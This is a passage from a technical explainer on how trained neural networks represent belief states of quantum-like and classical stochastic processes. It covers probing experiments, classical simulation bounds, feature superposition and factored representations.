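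In principle, $\log_2 N$ neurons have enough on/off patterns to label $N$ states, but computing the transitions between them can take more neurons. With two input symbols, specifying an arbitrary transition table takes on the order of $N\log N$ bits. A neuron that fires when a weighted sum of $k$ inputs passes a threshold can compute at most about $2^{k^2}$ different functions, so $k$ such neurons can implement at most about $2^{k^3}$ different updates. To cover all $N$-state automata, $k$ must therefore grow at least as fast as $(N\log N)^{1/3}$.

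Alon, Dewdney and Ott proved this lower bound in *Efficient simulation of finite automata by neural nets* (1991) and gave a construction that needs on the order of $N^{3/4}$ neurons. Horne and Hush reduced the upper bound to the order of $\sqrt N$ in *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations of finite state machines* (1996). If each neuron may have only two inputs, their upper bound is again proportional to $N$.

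These results are for arbitrary transition tables, most of which have no pattern to exploit. The ticking process has a very regular table, in which a tick returns the automaton to the start and every other step moves it one place around a cycle. A network can track the automaton's position by rotating a point in two real coordinates, for any $N$, provided the coordinates are precise enough to separate the $N$ positions. In addition to these two coordinates, the network needs neurons to carry out the rotation and the rescaling, but their number doesn't have to grow with $N$ as it does in the worst case.

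### Why real qubits keep their advantage

If a small network can imitate one qubit, one might hope to imitate a quantum computer with a larger network. Riechers and colleagues ask whether their results make this possible and answer no. Each additional qubit doubles the quantum dimension, so $N$ qubits have dimension $2^N$, and a linear model of their density matrix needs up to

$$\left(2^N\right)^2=2^{2N}$$

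real dimensions. One qubit needs at most four, 10 qubits up to about a million and 50 qubits up to about $10^{30}$.

Some processes need far fewer dimensions, because a network only has to represent the space spanned by the density matrices that occur, and only the part of it that affects the observed tokens. Riechers and Elliott point out that this part never has fewer dimensions than the smallest generalized hidden Markov model (GHMM) of the process.

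The state of an ideal quantum circuit also takes fewer numbers to describe than a general density matrix, because it is a single vector of $2^N$ complex amplitudes for $N$ qubits. Removing the overall length and phase leaves $2^{N+1}-2$ real numbers. Riechers and colleagues apply this count to RSA, a widely used encryption method that a large quantum computer could break by factoring numbers. They assume this would take 4,000 error-corrected qubits, which gives $2^{4001}-2$ neurons if each neuron stores one number. This is about $10^{1204}$, while the observable universe has roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. Even 300 qubits would require more neurons than there are atoms.

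The estimate covers only networks that store the whole quantum state at once. A classical computer can also calculate a quantum circuit's output probabilities by adding up the contributions from all its computational paths, one at a time. This takes little memory, but the number of steps generally grows exponentially. The estimate also doesn't rule out a classical factoring method that works without simulating a quantum circuit.

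For a single small quantum memory, the comparison is much less favourable to quantum hardware. A few floating-point numbers can approximate even Moon, which has no exact finite quantum model. Riechers and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports a quantum advantage say how far it holds against classical computers that use floating-point numbers.

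## What trained networks do on processes with no finite classical model

The beliefs of Bloch Walk, FRDN or Moon take only two or three coordinates to write down, so a network of ordinary width has ample room for them. But next-token training does not require the network to represent those coordinates. The network could instead copy the last few tokens, keep a counter, or memorise a separate prediction for every past it encounters. Riechers and colleagues trained small networks on the three processes, and on Mess3 for comparison, and looked for the belief vectors in their activations.

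### Sixteen networks

The experiments trained one network for each combination of four processes and four architectures, 16 in total. The architectures were a transformer, a plain recurrent network, and two recurrent designs (the GRU and the LSTM) with learned gates that control what the hidden state keeps. Each network had four layers of width 64 and read sequences of eight tokens. Most trained on about 512 million sequences, but the transformers for FRDN and Moon trained better with smaller batches and only about 6.4 million sequences. All runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies from run to run.

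After training the networks, Riechers and colleagues fed each one every possible past of one to eight tokens and joined the activations of all four layers at the latest token into one vector. They fitted a single linear map plus a constant from these vectors to the beliefs of the smallest GHMM, weighting each past by its probability. They excluded directions in which the activations barely varied, choosing the cut-off by cross-validation.

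In all 16 networks, the fitted map reproduced the predicted shape, such as the triangular fractal for Mess3 and the slice through the Bloch ball for Bloch Walk. Untrained networks of the same design gave much larger errors. This control matters because probing can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns.

For Bloch Walk, Riechers and colleagues also tracked the error during training. It fell by more than 80% in the first 20 to 40 epochs (at most about a million sequences), along with the prediction loss. Deeper layers gave better fits than early ones.

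### The classical rival

The networks might instead have learned a classical approximation, so Riechers and colleagues repeated the regression using the beliefs of a model that remembers only the last three tokens. For Bloch Walk this model has $4^3=64$ states, the same as the number of values in a layer, so a layer could in principle hold its beliefs. The fit stayed poor throughout training.

For every pair of pasts, they also compared the cosine similarity of the two true beliefs with that of the two beliefs that the probe read from the activations. For the smallest model, the two sets of cosines agreed with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00 in both the transformer and the LSTM. For the three-token model, the R² was 0.42 to 0.56 on Bloch Walk and 0.36 on Moon. The high figures add little to the regression, because cosines calculated from the probe's output have to match the true ones whenever the probe's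 errors are small.

The three-token model is also a weak baseline. Once three tokens have arrived, its belief is a vector with a single 1 and 63 zeros. To match it, the activations would have to encode exactly what the last three tokens were, spread over 63 independent directions. A good predictor of Bloch Walk doesn't need to do that, because a 0 followed by a 1 returns its belief exactly to its value before the two tokens, and it can then discard both.

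The three-token target also fits badly on Mess3, with an R² between 0.5 and 0.88, even though Mess3 has a three-state classical model. A bad fit to this target therefore shows that the network does not simply copy recent tokens, but the network could still be using a classical model.

The raw errors are also hard to compare because the two targets differ in scale. On Bloch Walk, a probe that always returned the average belief would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.5 for the smallest model and about 0.9 for the 64-state one. Riechers and colleagues avoid this problem in the training curves by dividing each error by that of the untrained network.

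A fairer comparison would be with a finite HMM fitted to Bloch Walk as closely as its size allows, but it would be hard to distinguish such a model from the quantum one with a linear probe. An HMM's next-token probabilities are a linear function of its belief, and the position in the Bloch disc is a linear function of the next-token probabilities. So if the HMM predicts well, the position in the disc can be approximately recovered from its belief by a linear map. A network in which a probe finds the disc could therefore be running a larger, approximate classical model.

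### When good odds already contain the belief

In Bloch Walk, the probabilities of the four tokens give the belief directly:

$$z=\frac{p_0-p_1}{0.137},\qquad x=\frac{p_2-p_3}{0.137}.$$

A network outputs logits, which are the logarithms of these probabilities up to a shared constant. The probabilities in Bloch Walk vary so little (from 0.181 to 0.319) that the logarithm is close to linear over their range, and the difference between the logits for 0 and 1 is proportional to $z$ to within 3%. In the recurrent networks, the logits are a linear map of the last layer's hidden state, so any such network that predicts Bloch Walk accurately must contain the disc in almost linear form in that state, however it computes the state.

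This means the Bloch Walk result shows little more than that the networks predict well. This also explains why the belief error fell along with the prediction loss, and why untrained networks fail the test.

Next-token probabilities determine the belief in Mess3 and Moon too. In Moon, however, taking logarithms badly distorts the curve of beliefs. An a never directly follows another a, so the ideal logit for a drops to minus infinity after each reset. Accurate logits are therefore not enough for a linear probe to recover the curve, which makes the good fit on Moon more informative than the one on Bloch Walk.

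FRDN is the more informative case. It has only two tokens, so a next-token forecast is a single number, while the belief has three free coordinates. The outputs of a linear map of one number all lie on a straight line, so such a map cannot recover the belief from the forecast alone.

A token a resets the memory of FRDN, and from then on the belief depends only on how many b's have followed. With the experiment's settings, the run-length formula gives these odds:

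| b's since the last a | Chance that the next token is a | Share of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 48% |
| 1 | 55% | 29% |
| 2 | 75% | 13% |
| 3 | 8% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 43% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 76% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 29% | 0.4% |
| 7 | 28% | 0.3% |

The chance of an a is almost the same after two b's as after five. If the next token is another b, the chance drops to 8% in the first case and 29% in the second. The chance is also nearly the same after six b's as after seven, but after one more b it is 28% and 73%, respectively. A network that kept only its current forecast would confuse these pasts and make worse predictions one token later.

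Riechers and colleagues report that all four architectures fit the FRDN beliefs better than the untrained networks and the three-token model did. They plot the errors as bars without printing values, and leave FRDN out of the cosine comparison. The pasts that make FRDN interesting are rare. Five or more b's have passed since the last a only about 3% of the time. The regression weights pasts by probability, so a network could fail to distinguish the rare ones with little effect on its score.

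A more serious difficulty is that FRDN's 510 pasts of one to eight tokens lead to only 16 different beliefs: eight for the possible counts since an a, and eight for pasts that contain no a. Suppose a network kept a classical counter, with an independent direction in activation space for each of these 16 cases. A linear map can send 16 independent directions to any 16 points, so the probe would reproduce the FRDN geometry perfectly even though the counter performs no rotations.

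Running a recurrent network on longer sequences could show whether it uses a counter or a rotating vector, because a counter built for eight tokens would fail beyond that length while a rotating vector would still work. Riechers and colleagues tested only pasts that fit the training window.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that is missing for FRDN. Six open language models were given long sequences from 40 HMMs, without further training, and their activations were probed for the beliefs. In two of the four families of processes, Wing and Strata, there are only two tokens, and the next-token probabilities generally don't fully determine the belief. In these families, the activations predicted the beliefs better than the exact next-token probabilities or their logarithms did. This is good evidence that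 networks far larger than the toy ones also represent more than the next-token probabilities. But all 40 processes have finite HMMs, so the study doesn't test processes with no finite classical model.

### Eight tokens are few

The classical impossibility results concern sequences of unlimited length. Over a window of eight tokens, every process has a finite classical model, such as a table with one state per past. Bloch Walk has 87,380 pasts of one to eight tokens. Adjacent tokens 0 and 1 cancel in either order, as do 2 and 3, so these pasts lead to at most 13,121 beliefs. A finite classical machine could therefore match exactly what each of the 16 networks did on its test data.

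A related worry is that the Bloch Walk networks memorised their training data. They trained on 512 million sequences, but only 65,536 distinct sequences exist, so each appeared thousands of times on average. The probe then used the same sequences. A network that had memorised the right probabilities for each one would still show the disc, because the disc can be recovered from those probabilities.

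Tests with longer windows largely remove the concern about memorisation, because there are too many possible sequences for any network to memorise. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk in parallel and merged their outputs into one stream with 432 distinct tokens. The transformers recovered the belief geometry of each component, with similar results for windows of 8, 33 and 101 tokens. The Bloch Walk copies still have the other weakness, because their next-token probabilities determine the belief.

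The probe in these experiments is also trained on the beliefs it is meant to find. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for the parts of a five-part process of this kind without training on the beliefs. Its method clusters the directions found by a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions), then fits a shape with corners to each cluster. It recovered all five parts, with a mean R² of 0.61 on held-out data. That is well below what a supervised probe achieves, and a shape with corners is poorly suited to finding a disc, but the result suggests that the geometry is prominent enough to find without supervision.

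Riechers and colleagues did not calculate how small a classical model could be and still match Bloch Walk over eight tokens as closely as the networks did. Wu and colleagues did the equivalent for their photon experiment by bounding the error of every classical model with a one-bit memory. Without such a bound, "no finite classical model" describes the process that generated the training data, not the task the networks solved.

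### How attention builds the geometry

An attention head can only add up separate contributions from earlier positions, each of which depends only on what that position holds. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what an observer with this limitation would believe. If $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $\pi$ its long-run distribution, the constrained belief is

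$$r=\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\Big(\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\Big).$$

Each token $z_s$ contributes the correction that would be right if it were the only token seen. The formula leaves out how tokens change one another's meaning.

In Mess3, the correction from a token $n$ steps back shrinks by the factor $(1-3x)^n$, because the hidden state may have changed since then. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, one of the tested settings, the factor is 0.55 per step. A single *a* raises the belief in state 1 from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267. An *a* one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, or 0.147. Adding both corrections to 0.333 gives 0.747, close to the exact belief of 0.735. But in a long run of *a*'s, the sum climbs to 0.926, while the exact belief never exceeds about 0.818.

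Piotrowski and colleagues found the fractal formed by these constrained beliefs in one-layer transformers, between the attention step and the feed-forward network. Simplex stresses that the pictures of this fractal come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without any information about beliefs. The attention weights decayed with distance at the predicted rate and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The feed-forward network then transformed the constrained fractal into the exact one.

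The theory also predicted that a single attention head would not be enough when x is above 1/3. In that range, the factor $1-3x$ is negative and the hidden state tends to change at each step, so seeing the symbol a is evidence for state 1 at that moment and against it one step later. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce these alternating signs, but two heads can if one pushes toward a corner of the triangle and the other pushes away. One-head networks did predict worse in this range and showed an incomplete geometry, while two-head networks matched the theory.

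The match with the formula is good for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and worse outside that range. Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for the warping step, and they studied only Mess3.

The same scheme would work poorly for Bloch Walk. Its counterpart of the factor $1-3x$ is 1/52, or about 0.019, so tokens before the latest one barely affect the sum. After the tokens 00, the sum gives a $z$ of 0.280, while the exact value is 0.511. After 02, it gives 0.005 instead of −0.264. Nearly all the information lies in how the tokens combine. A transformer that predicts Bloch Walk must therefore build the disc another way, perhaps with attention weights that depend on the tokens, or over several layers. Riechers and colleagues found better fits in deeper layers, which is consistent with this, but nobody has yet traced the mechanism as Piotrowski and colleagues did for Mess3.

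### Whether the network uses what the probe finds

Researchers can test whether a network uses the belief that a probe decodes by changing the activations so that the probe decodes a different belief, then checking whether the network's predictions change to match.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, did this with the original Mess3 transformer of Shai and colleagues. An ordinary least-squares probe read the beliefs almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00009. Steering with the same probe had virtually no effect on the output. The reason lies in how least squares assigns weights. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight is

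$$w=\frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance of the activations}},$$

so a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a trace of correlation. A single direction, with a variance of about $10^{-18}$, held 91.5% of the probe's squared weight.

Emneby and colleagues then added a penalty on large weights (ridge regression). The new probe recovered the beliefs less accurately, with an error of 0.004. But when they steered with it, the error of the resulting predictions fell from 0.214 to 0.00195, close to the 0.00188 reached by a method that chooses directions purely for their effect on the output.

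So the transformer contains belief directions that control its predictions of Mess3, but they differ from the directions that gave the cleanest picture of the belief triangle. Both methods that steered successfully showed a visibly distorted triangle. Some distortion is expected because they were applied at the final normalisation. Only the map to the three logits comes after it, so only two directions there can affect the predictions, and these carry logarithms of probabilities, which bend the triangle. The test therefore gives little evidence about how earlier layers use the belief.

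The finding is still relevant to the 16 networks. Riechers and colleagues discarded the directions with the least variance, but they chose the cut-off by how well the probe decoded held-out pasts. On Mess3, Emneby and colleagues found that this criterion does not detect the problem, because their useless probe decoded held-out pasts about ten times better than the one that worked. Some of the near-perfect agreement on Bloch Walk, FRDN and Moon could therefore come from directions that the networks never use.

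Evidence from other networks is mixed. When Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief at the last ten positions in their language models, the predictions followed the new belief, while random replacements did not have this effect. They caution that the part of the belief that determines the next token could explain the shift. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) also steered small transformers in *Beliefs in feedback*, though not on every process they tried. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), a probe read the beliefs in the language model OLMo-2-1B with a high R², but interventions failed even when they replaced the whole residual stream.

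All of these interventions used processes with finite HMMs. For Bloch Walk, FRDN and Moon, the only published evidence that networks hold the belief vectors comes from probes. A recurrent network that predicts well can hardly avoid using the belief in some way, since it carries forward only its hidden state. The hidden state must therefore contain the belief's information, but it need not have the flat geometry in which the probe finds it.

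### Which classical bound the networks go below

After any past that fits the window, a fixed linear map recovers the belief from the activations. The recovered belief has two coordinates for Bloch Walk and Moon and three for FRDN, while an exact classical belief vector for any of these processes would need infinitely many entries. The networks therefore represent the belief with fewer coordinates than the classical minimum, to within the error of the fit. Each count is one less than the process's linear dimension, but only because normalization fixes one coordinate, so the networks do not improve on that dimension.

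The count covers only what the probe reads out. Each network had 64 activations in every layer, and a regression onto two or three targets does not measure anything else those activations hold. Measuring that requires counting the directions in which the activations vary.

The experiments also did not measure entropy, distinct states or bits, and the classical limits on exact prediction still hold for those measures. On FRDN, a classical counter needs 4 bits to cover all 16 beliefs that can arise within eight tokens, while the activations that the probe reads take 8,192 bits (256 numbers at 32-bit precision).

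## Feature superposition and overlapping belief states

The belief vectors that probes find in networks are rarely at right angles to one another. Interpretability researchers had an explanation for overlapping directions in activations, called *feature superposition* (unrelated to quantum superposition), years before anyone trained a network on Bloch Walk. On this account, a network stores more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in French") than it has dimensions, and their directions overlap because there are too few dimensions for them all to be at right angles. If belief states overlapped for the same reason, their small number of coordinates would be a form of lossy compression, and a wider network would remove the need for it.

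### A toy model with more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks do store extra features in this way if the features are rare. The input to their model is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values, each of which is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m<n$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

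$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b).$$

The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and column $W_i$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L=\sum_x\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2 .$$

Without the ReLU, the best network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. It does the same with the ReLU as long as most features are active most of the time. As features are active less often, the network stores more of them along overlapping directions. Reading out one feature then also picks up a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own, an error called *interference*.

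In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only the difference $h=f_1-f_2$. The decoder interprets a positive $h$ as the first feature and a negative $h$ as the second. It errs only when both features are active and cancel, which happens once in 400 inputs at $p=0.05$. The expected squared error is then 0.005, compared with 0.05 for a network that stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other. A linear decoder explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, because it cannot set negative values to zero.

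With more dimensions, the directions settle into regular figures. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, form a pentagon in the plane. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms. They also measured each feature's share of a dimension. For directions of equal length, the share is

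$$D_i=\frac{1}{\sum_j\cos^2\theta_{ij}},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the directions of features $i$ and $j$, and the sum includes feature $i$ itself. This gives 1/2 for a feature in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. They suspected that figures this tidy are partly a quirk of the toy model.

### How many directions fit

If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with width. Suppose one draws $N$ unit vectors at random in $n$ dimensions. The inner product of two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, and the chance that it exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. There are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds $\epsilon$ is below $N^2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$. A set in which no pair does so must therefore exist whenever

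$$N\le e^{\,n\epsilon^2/4}.$$

For 1,000 dimensions and $\epsilon=0.2$, this guarantees about 22,000 directions. Doubling the width squares the number, to about 485 million.

These directions are useful only if few features are active at once. If five active features each overlap by 0.2 with an inactive sixth, their overlaps can add up to a reading of 1, as if the sixth were fully active. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map that can read every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs a width that grows only in proportion to $k$, apart from logarithmic factors.

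Superposition reduces the number of dimensions a network needs, but not the number of bits. Specifying which 10 of 22,000 features are active takes about 122 bits, and the activations must have at least that many bits however the feature directions are arranged. Features can share dimensions when the activations are precise enough to hold this information. A thousand 32-bit activations, for example, have 32,000 bits.

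### Storing features and computing with them

Computing new features takes far more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study networks that must compute a list of $m'$ features, each of which is true when two given inputs are both true. Reordering the list gives a different task, so there are at least $m'!$ possible tasks. The parameters must specify which task the network performs, which takes on the order of $m'\log m'$ bits. A network with $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers and bits per weight has on the order of $n^2$ bits in its parameters, so it can compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ features. Adler and Shavit also construct a network within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

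The limit applies to an architecture that can perform every version of the task with suitable weights. A single fixed function may need much less. Hänni and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, compute all pairwise combinations of $d$ inputs with about $\sqrt d$ neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that a linear map can read all these combinations from suitable random layers. A computed feature that a probe finds may therefore also be present in an untrained layer.

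Evidence that training produces such circuits has been harder to get. Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs and got a lower error than a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the others. Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to a linear mixing of the inputs in the training target, and found that the advantage vanished when they removed the mixing. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed the loss function instead. Their network handled only half the inputs when trained on squared error, but handled all 100, using five to seven neurons for each, when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily.

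### Correlated features

The toy model's features are independent, so overlap between them is always harmful. Words in real text are correlated, so overlap between their directions can help. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle, with "Christmas" near "December". When "December" appears, this overlap raises the reading for "Christmas", which is usually correct. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.

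The overlap still depends on a shortage of dimensions. In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations run in a circle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in the same circle. With six to ten dimensions, they placed features in opposite pairs. With twelve, they gave every feature its own perpendicular direction. A penalty on large weights also favours overlap, because sharing directions among correlated features takes smaller weights than storing each at full length.

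The harm from overlap between two features depends on more than the angle between them. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines an *effective interference* that also depends on how often the two are active together. It is zero at any angle if the features are never active together.

The features of a trained network are unknown, so they must be estimated before superposition can be measured. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimates them with a sparse autoencoder. The paper then calculates each learned direction's share $p_i$ of the total activation and takes $e^{H(p)}$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy in natural units, as the effective number of features. Dividing this by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the known value. It still depends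 on how well the autoencoder's directions match the network's features, and it doesn't distinguish between reasons for overlap.

### One octagon, three kinds of overlap

A small made-up process shows how different those reasons can be. Eight tokens, numbered 0 to 7, sit in a circle. After token $j$, the next token is $x$ with probability

$$P(x\mid j)=\frac18\left(1+\frac12\cos\frac{2\pi(x-j)}{8}\right).$$

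After a 0, another 0 has probability 0.188, a 1 or a 7 has 0.169 each, and a 4 has 0.063. A predictor needs only the latest token, so there are eight equally likely causal states and $C_\mu$ is 3 bits, although the past contains just 0.093 bits of information about the future. The eight forecasts are combinations of a constant, a cosine and a sine, so the linear dimension is three. Two coordinates are enough to specify the belief, and the eight beliefs form a regular octagon. A network with two activations therefore has far fewer activations than there are causal states, but exactly as many as the belief has coordinates.

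Suppose first that the octagon is a case of feature superposition, with eight features of the form "the last token was 0" represented in two dimensions instead of eight. The toy model can do this without error. If each direction has a squared length of 3.41 and the bias is −2.41, the readout is 1 for the right token and the ReLU sets all the others to zero. However, the model can't handle combinations of features. If features 0 and 2 were both active, the decoder would give each of them a reading of 1 and the absent feature 1 a reading of 2.41. Here only one token can be the latest, so the effective interference is zero. In a layer with eight or more dimensions, the features would not need to overlap.

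This account does not determine which token goes to which corner. There are 2,520 ways to assign the tokens, not counting rotations and reflections, and the toy model stores the last token equally well with all of them.

The assignment of tokens to corners strongly affects how well a linear map can predict the next token. If neighbouring tokens are at neighbouring corners, every next-token probability is a linear function of the position. A linear map to the network's logits then captures all but about 0.002 of the available 0.093 bits, with the small loss due to the logarithm. If each token is instead three corners on from the previous one, the positions still identify the last token, but the best linear map to the logits captures none of the available bits, so the network would need a nonlinear step to use its memory.

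The overlap between belief states contains information about their futures. Riechers and colleagues call this "purposeful non-orthogonality" and give the exact relation: if one belief vector is a weighted sum of two others, its forecast is the same weighted sum of their forecasts. In the octagon, the centre is halfway between tokens 0 and 4 and also halfway between 1 and 5. A feature decoder could not tell these two mixtures apart, but prediction doesn't require it, because both mixtures give every next token probability 1/8 and lead to the same later forecasts.

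The angle between two activation vectors says little by itself, though, because an invertible change of coordinates alters it without affecting any forecast.

The belief representation loses no predictive information, but it makes the last token harder to decode. A linear probe for "the last token was 0" would explain only 2/7 of the variance, even though a nonlinear decoder could identify all eight tokens. Moving the beliefs out of their plane would not improve prediction even in a wider network, because width does not change how similar the futures are.

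The octagon's corners can also represent eight qubit states spaced evenly around a circle on the Bloch sphere. These states can generate this process with an entropy of 1 bit instead of 3, but the best measurement identifies the last token only a quarter of the time. Making the states perpendicular would require a larger quantum memory and raise the entropy back to 3 bits. A network that stores the octagon as ordinary numbers keeps all eight states distinguishable, so it saves dimensions but does not reduce entropy.

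### Observations that would separate the explanations

A first test is to train the same network several times and compare where the tokens end up. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports such a comparison for classifiers with 30 classes in 10 dimensions. With uncorrelated inputs, the angles between labelled classes had an average correlation of 0.17 between training runs. With correlations across all inputs, the average was 0.88. Correlated features can therefore produce a reproducible arrangement, so reproducibility alone does not prove that the tokens' futures determine the arrangement. The eight-token process avoids this problem because every pair of "last token" features has the same correlation. If the tokens always came out in circular order, that order would have to come from the forecasts.

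One could also change the forecasts without changing the features. Replacing $x-j$ with $3(x-j)$ in the formula keeps all eight tokens equally common but changes which tokens have similar futures. The corners should then be reassigned if the network represents beliefs, but show no systematic change if it only packs features.

A third possibility is to set the activations halfway between the points for tokens 0 and 2. If the position of the activations represents belief, the network's output should be close to the average of the two forecasts. The toy decoder would instead detect no active features.

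Layer width is a less reliable guide. The networks that Riechers and colleagues trained had 64 activations per layer for beliefs with two or three coordinates, which seems to rule out a shortage of space. But Bloch Walk has thousands of distinct beliefs within eight tokens, and if each counts as a separate feature, one can still argue that there are too many for the layer. FRDN is a better case because it has only 16 distinct beliefs. If a layer of 64 gave each belief its own perpendicular direction, the average activations for the 16 beliefs would span 15 dimensions around their mean. They would span only three if the network kept only the belief's coordinates.

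Even 15 dimensions would not show that the network fails to represent the belief, because transformers also keep information that is no longer useful for prediction. *Toy transformers may represent belief state geometry* studies transformers trained on a process in which a coin toss matters for a while and then becomes irrelevant. The result of the toss remained readable in the residual stream long afterwards. Removing it then did not affect the predictions, but removing it while it still mattered sharply increased the loss.

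### Networks narrower than the linear dimension

The most direct test would be to reduce the network's width until the belief state no longer fits. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for a process that has a known linear dimension and doesn't split into independent parts. Large language models may well be narrower than the linear dimension of text, but no one knows that dimension.

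The coin experiments come closest to testing this. Contrary to expectation, narrowing the residual stream did not force out the useless toss, probably because attention can look it up again in earlier positions. When the process contained many such coins, narrower models did lose some of them, starting with the oldest. The experiments show which surplus information is lost first, but they did not compare the widths with the linear dimension, so they don't show what happens to information the network needs.

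In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) varied the length of training on Mess3 while keeping the width fixed. Over 10 million steps, ten times as many as Shai and colleagues used, the error of the probed beliefs fell smoothly along with the prediction loss. In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe error later rose again and then began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer may settle on a representation near the exact belief, and leaves the effect of the number of embedding dimensions to future work. Simplex mentions a hackathon project on how limits on model capacity affect belief states.

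Recurrent networks are a cleaner test because their hidden state is their only memory. Sharma and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained recurrent networks with two hidden dimensions to repeat sparse inputs after a delay. The solutions they analysed kept five features with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two steps and one with longer delays. To delay two features by two steps, a network has to hold six values, the current value and the two previous values of each feature. An exact linear memory would need six dimensions, but these networks used two, with some interference between the values, which is feature superposition across time steps. However, the task tested recall of mostly zero inputs, and the analysed geometries appeared in only about 8% to 54% of the trained models.

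One could train recurrent networks with one to four hidden dimensions on next-token prediction for FRDN, using sequences long enough that a simple counter fails. If networks with fewer than three dimensions failed, that would suggest that the networks rely on a linear belief vector. But they could also succeed, because a single precise coordinate can store the number of b's since the last a, if later layers decode it nonlinearly. The same experiment with a transformer would need a carefully chosen architecture, because standard layer normalization subtracts the mean of the activations and fixes their length, so it can output only two possible vectors when the residual stream has width two.

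## Factored representations: fewer dimensions than the best linear model

A network can be narrower than the linear dimension of a process and still predict it well if the process consists of separate parts. One example is two copies of the simple non-unifilar source running side by side. In each copy, only state B can emit a 1, and it does so half the time. At each step the observer sees one of four tokens, one for each possible pair of outputs.

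The two sources have four joint states, so a belief about them has four entries. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the probabilities that the first and the second source are in B. Because the sources are independent, the entries for AA, AB, BA and BB are

$$(1-b_1)(1-b_2),\quad (1-b_1)\,b_2,\quad b_1(1-b_2),\quad b_1b_2 .$$

Normalization leaves three free coordinates, for example $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_1b_2$. The beliefs then lie on a saddle-shaped surface in three-dimensional space. Dropping $b_1b_2$ flattens the surface without merging any points, so $b_1$ and $b_2$ are enough to specify the belief.

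A linear model still needs a third dimension because the probability that both sources emit a 1, $b_1b_2/4$, is not a linear function of $b_1$ and $b_2$. Each source's $b$ is 0 right after it emits a 1, and 2/3 after two further zeros. A linear function of $b_1$ and $b_2$ that correctly gives 0 at (0, 0), (2/3, 0) and (0, 2/3) is zero everywhere, but the true probability at (2/3, 2/3) is 1/9.

The linear dimension of the pair is therefore four, the product of two and two. This holds in general for independent processes, because the joint table of futures given pasts contains the products of entries from the separate tables, and its rank is the product of their ranks. For $N$ parts with linear dimensions $d_1,\ldots,d_N$, the free coordinates are

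$$\text{joint: } \prod_n d_n-1,\qquad\qquad \text{separate: } \sum_n (d_n-1).$$

Five parts of dimension three need 242 coordinates jointly and 10 separately. For twenty such parts, the numbers are about 3.5 billion and 40.

A *factored representation* keeps separate beliefs instead of one joint belief. It can use fewer dimensions than the best linear model without violating the rank bound, which applies only to linear readouts from a single vector. It doesn't reduce the entropy or the number of states, because the separate beliefs and the joint belief determine each other. Two pasts therefore lead to the same separate beliefs exactly when they lead to the same joint belief.

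Ten coordinates aren't an absolute minimum either, since with unlimited precision one could interleave the digits of ten numbers into a single number and recover all ten from it. A network more plausibly stores separate beliefs, because decoding them takes only multiplication.

### When separate beliefs lose nothing

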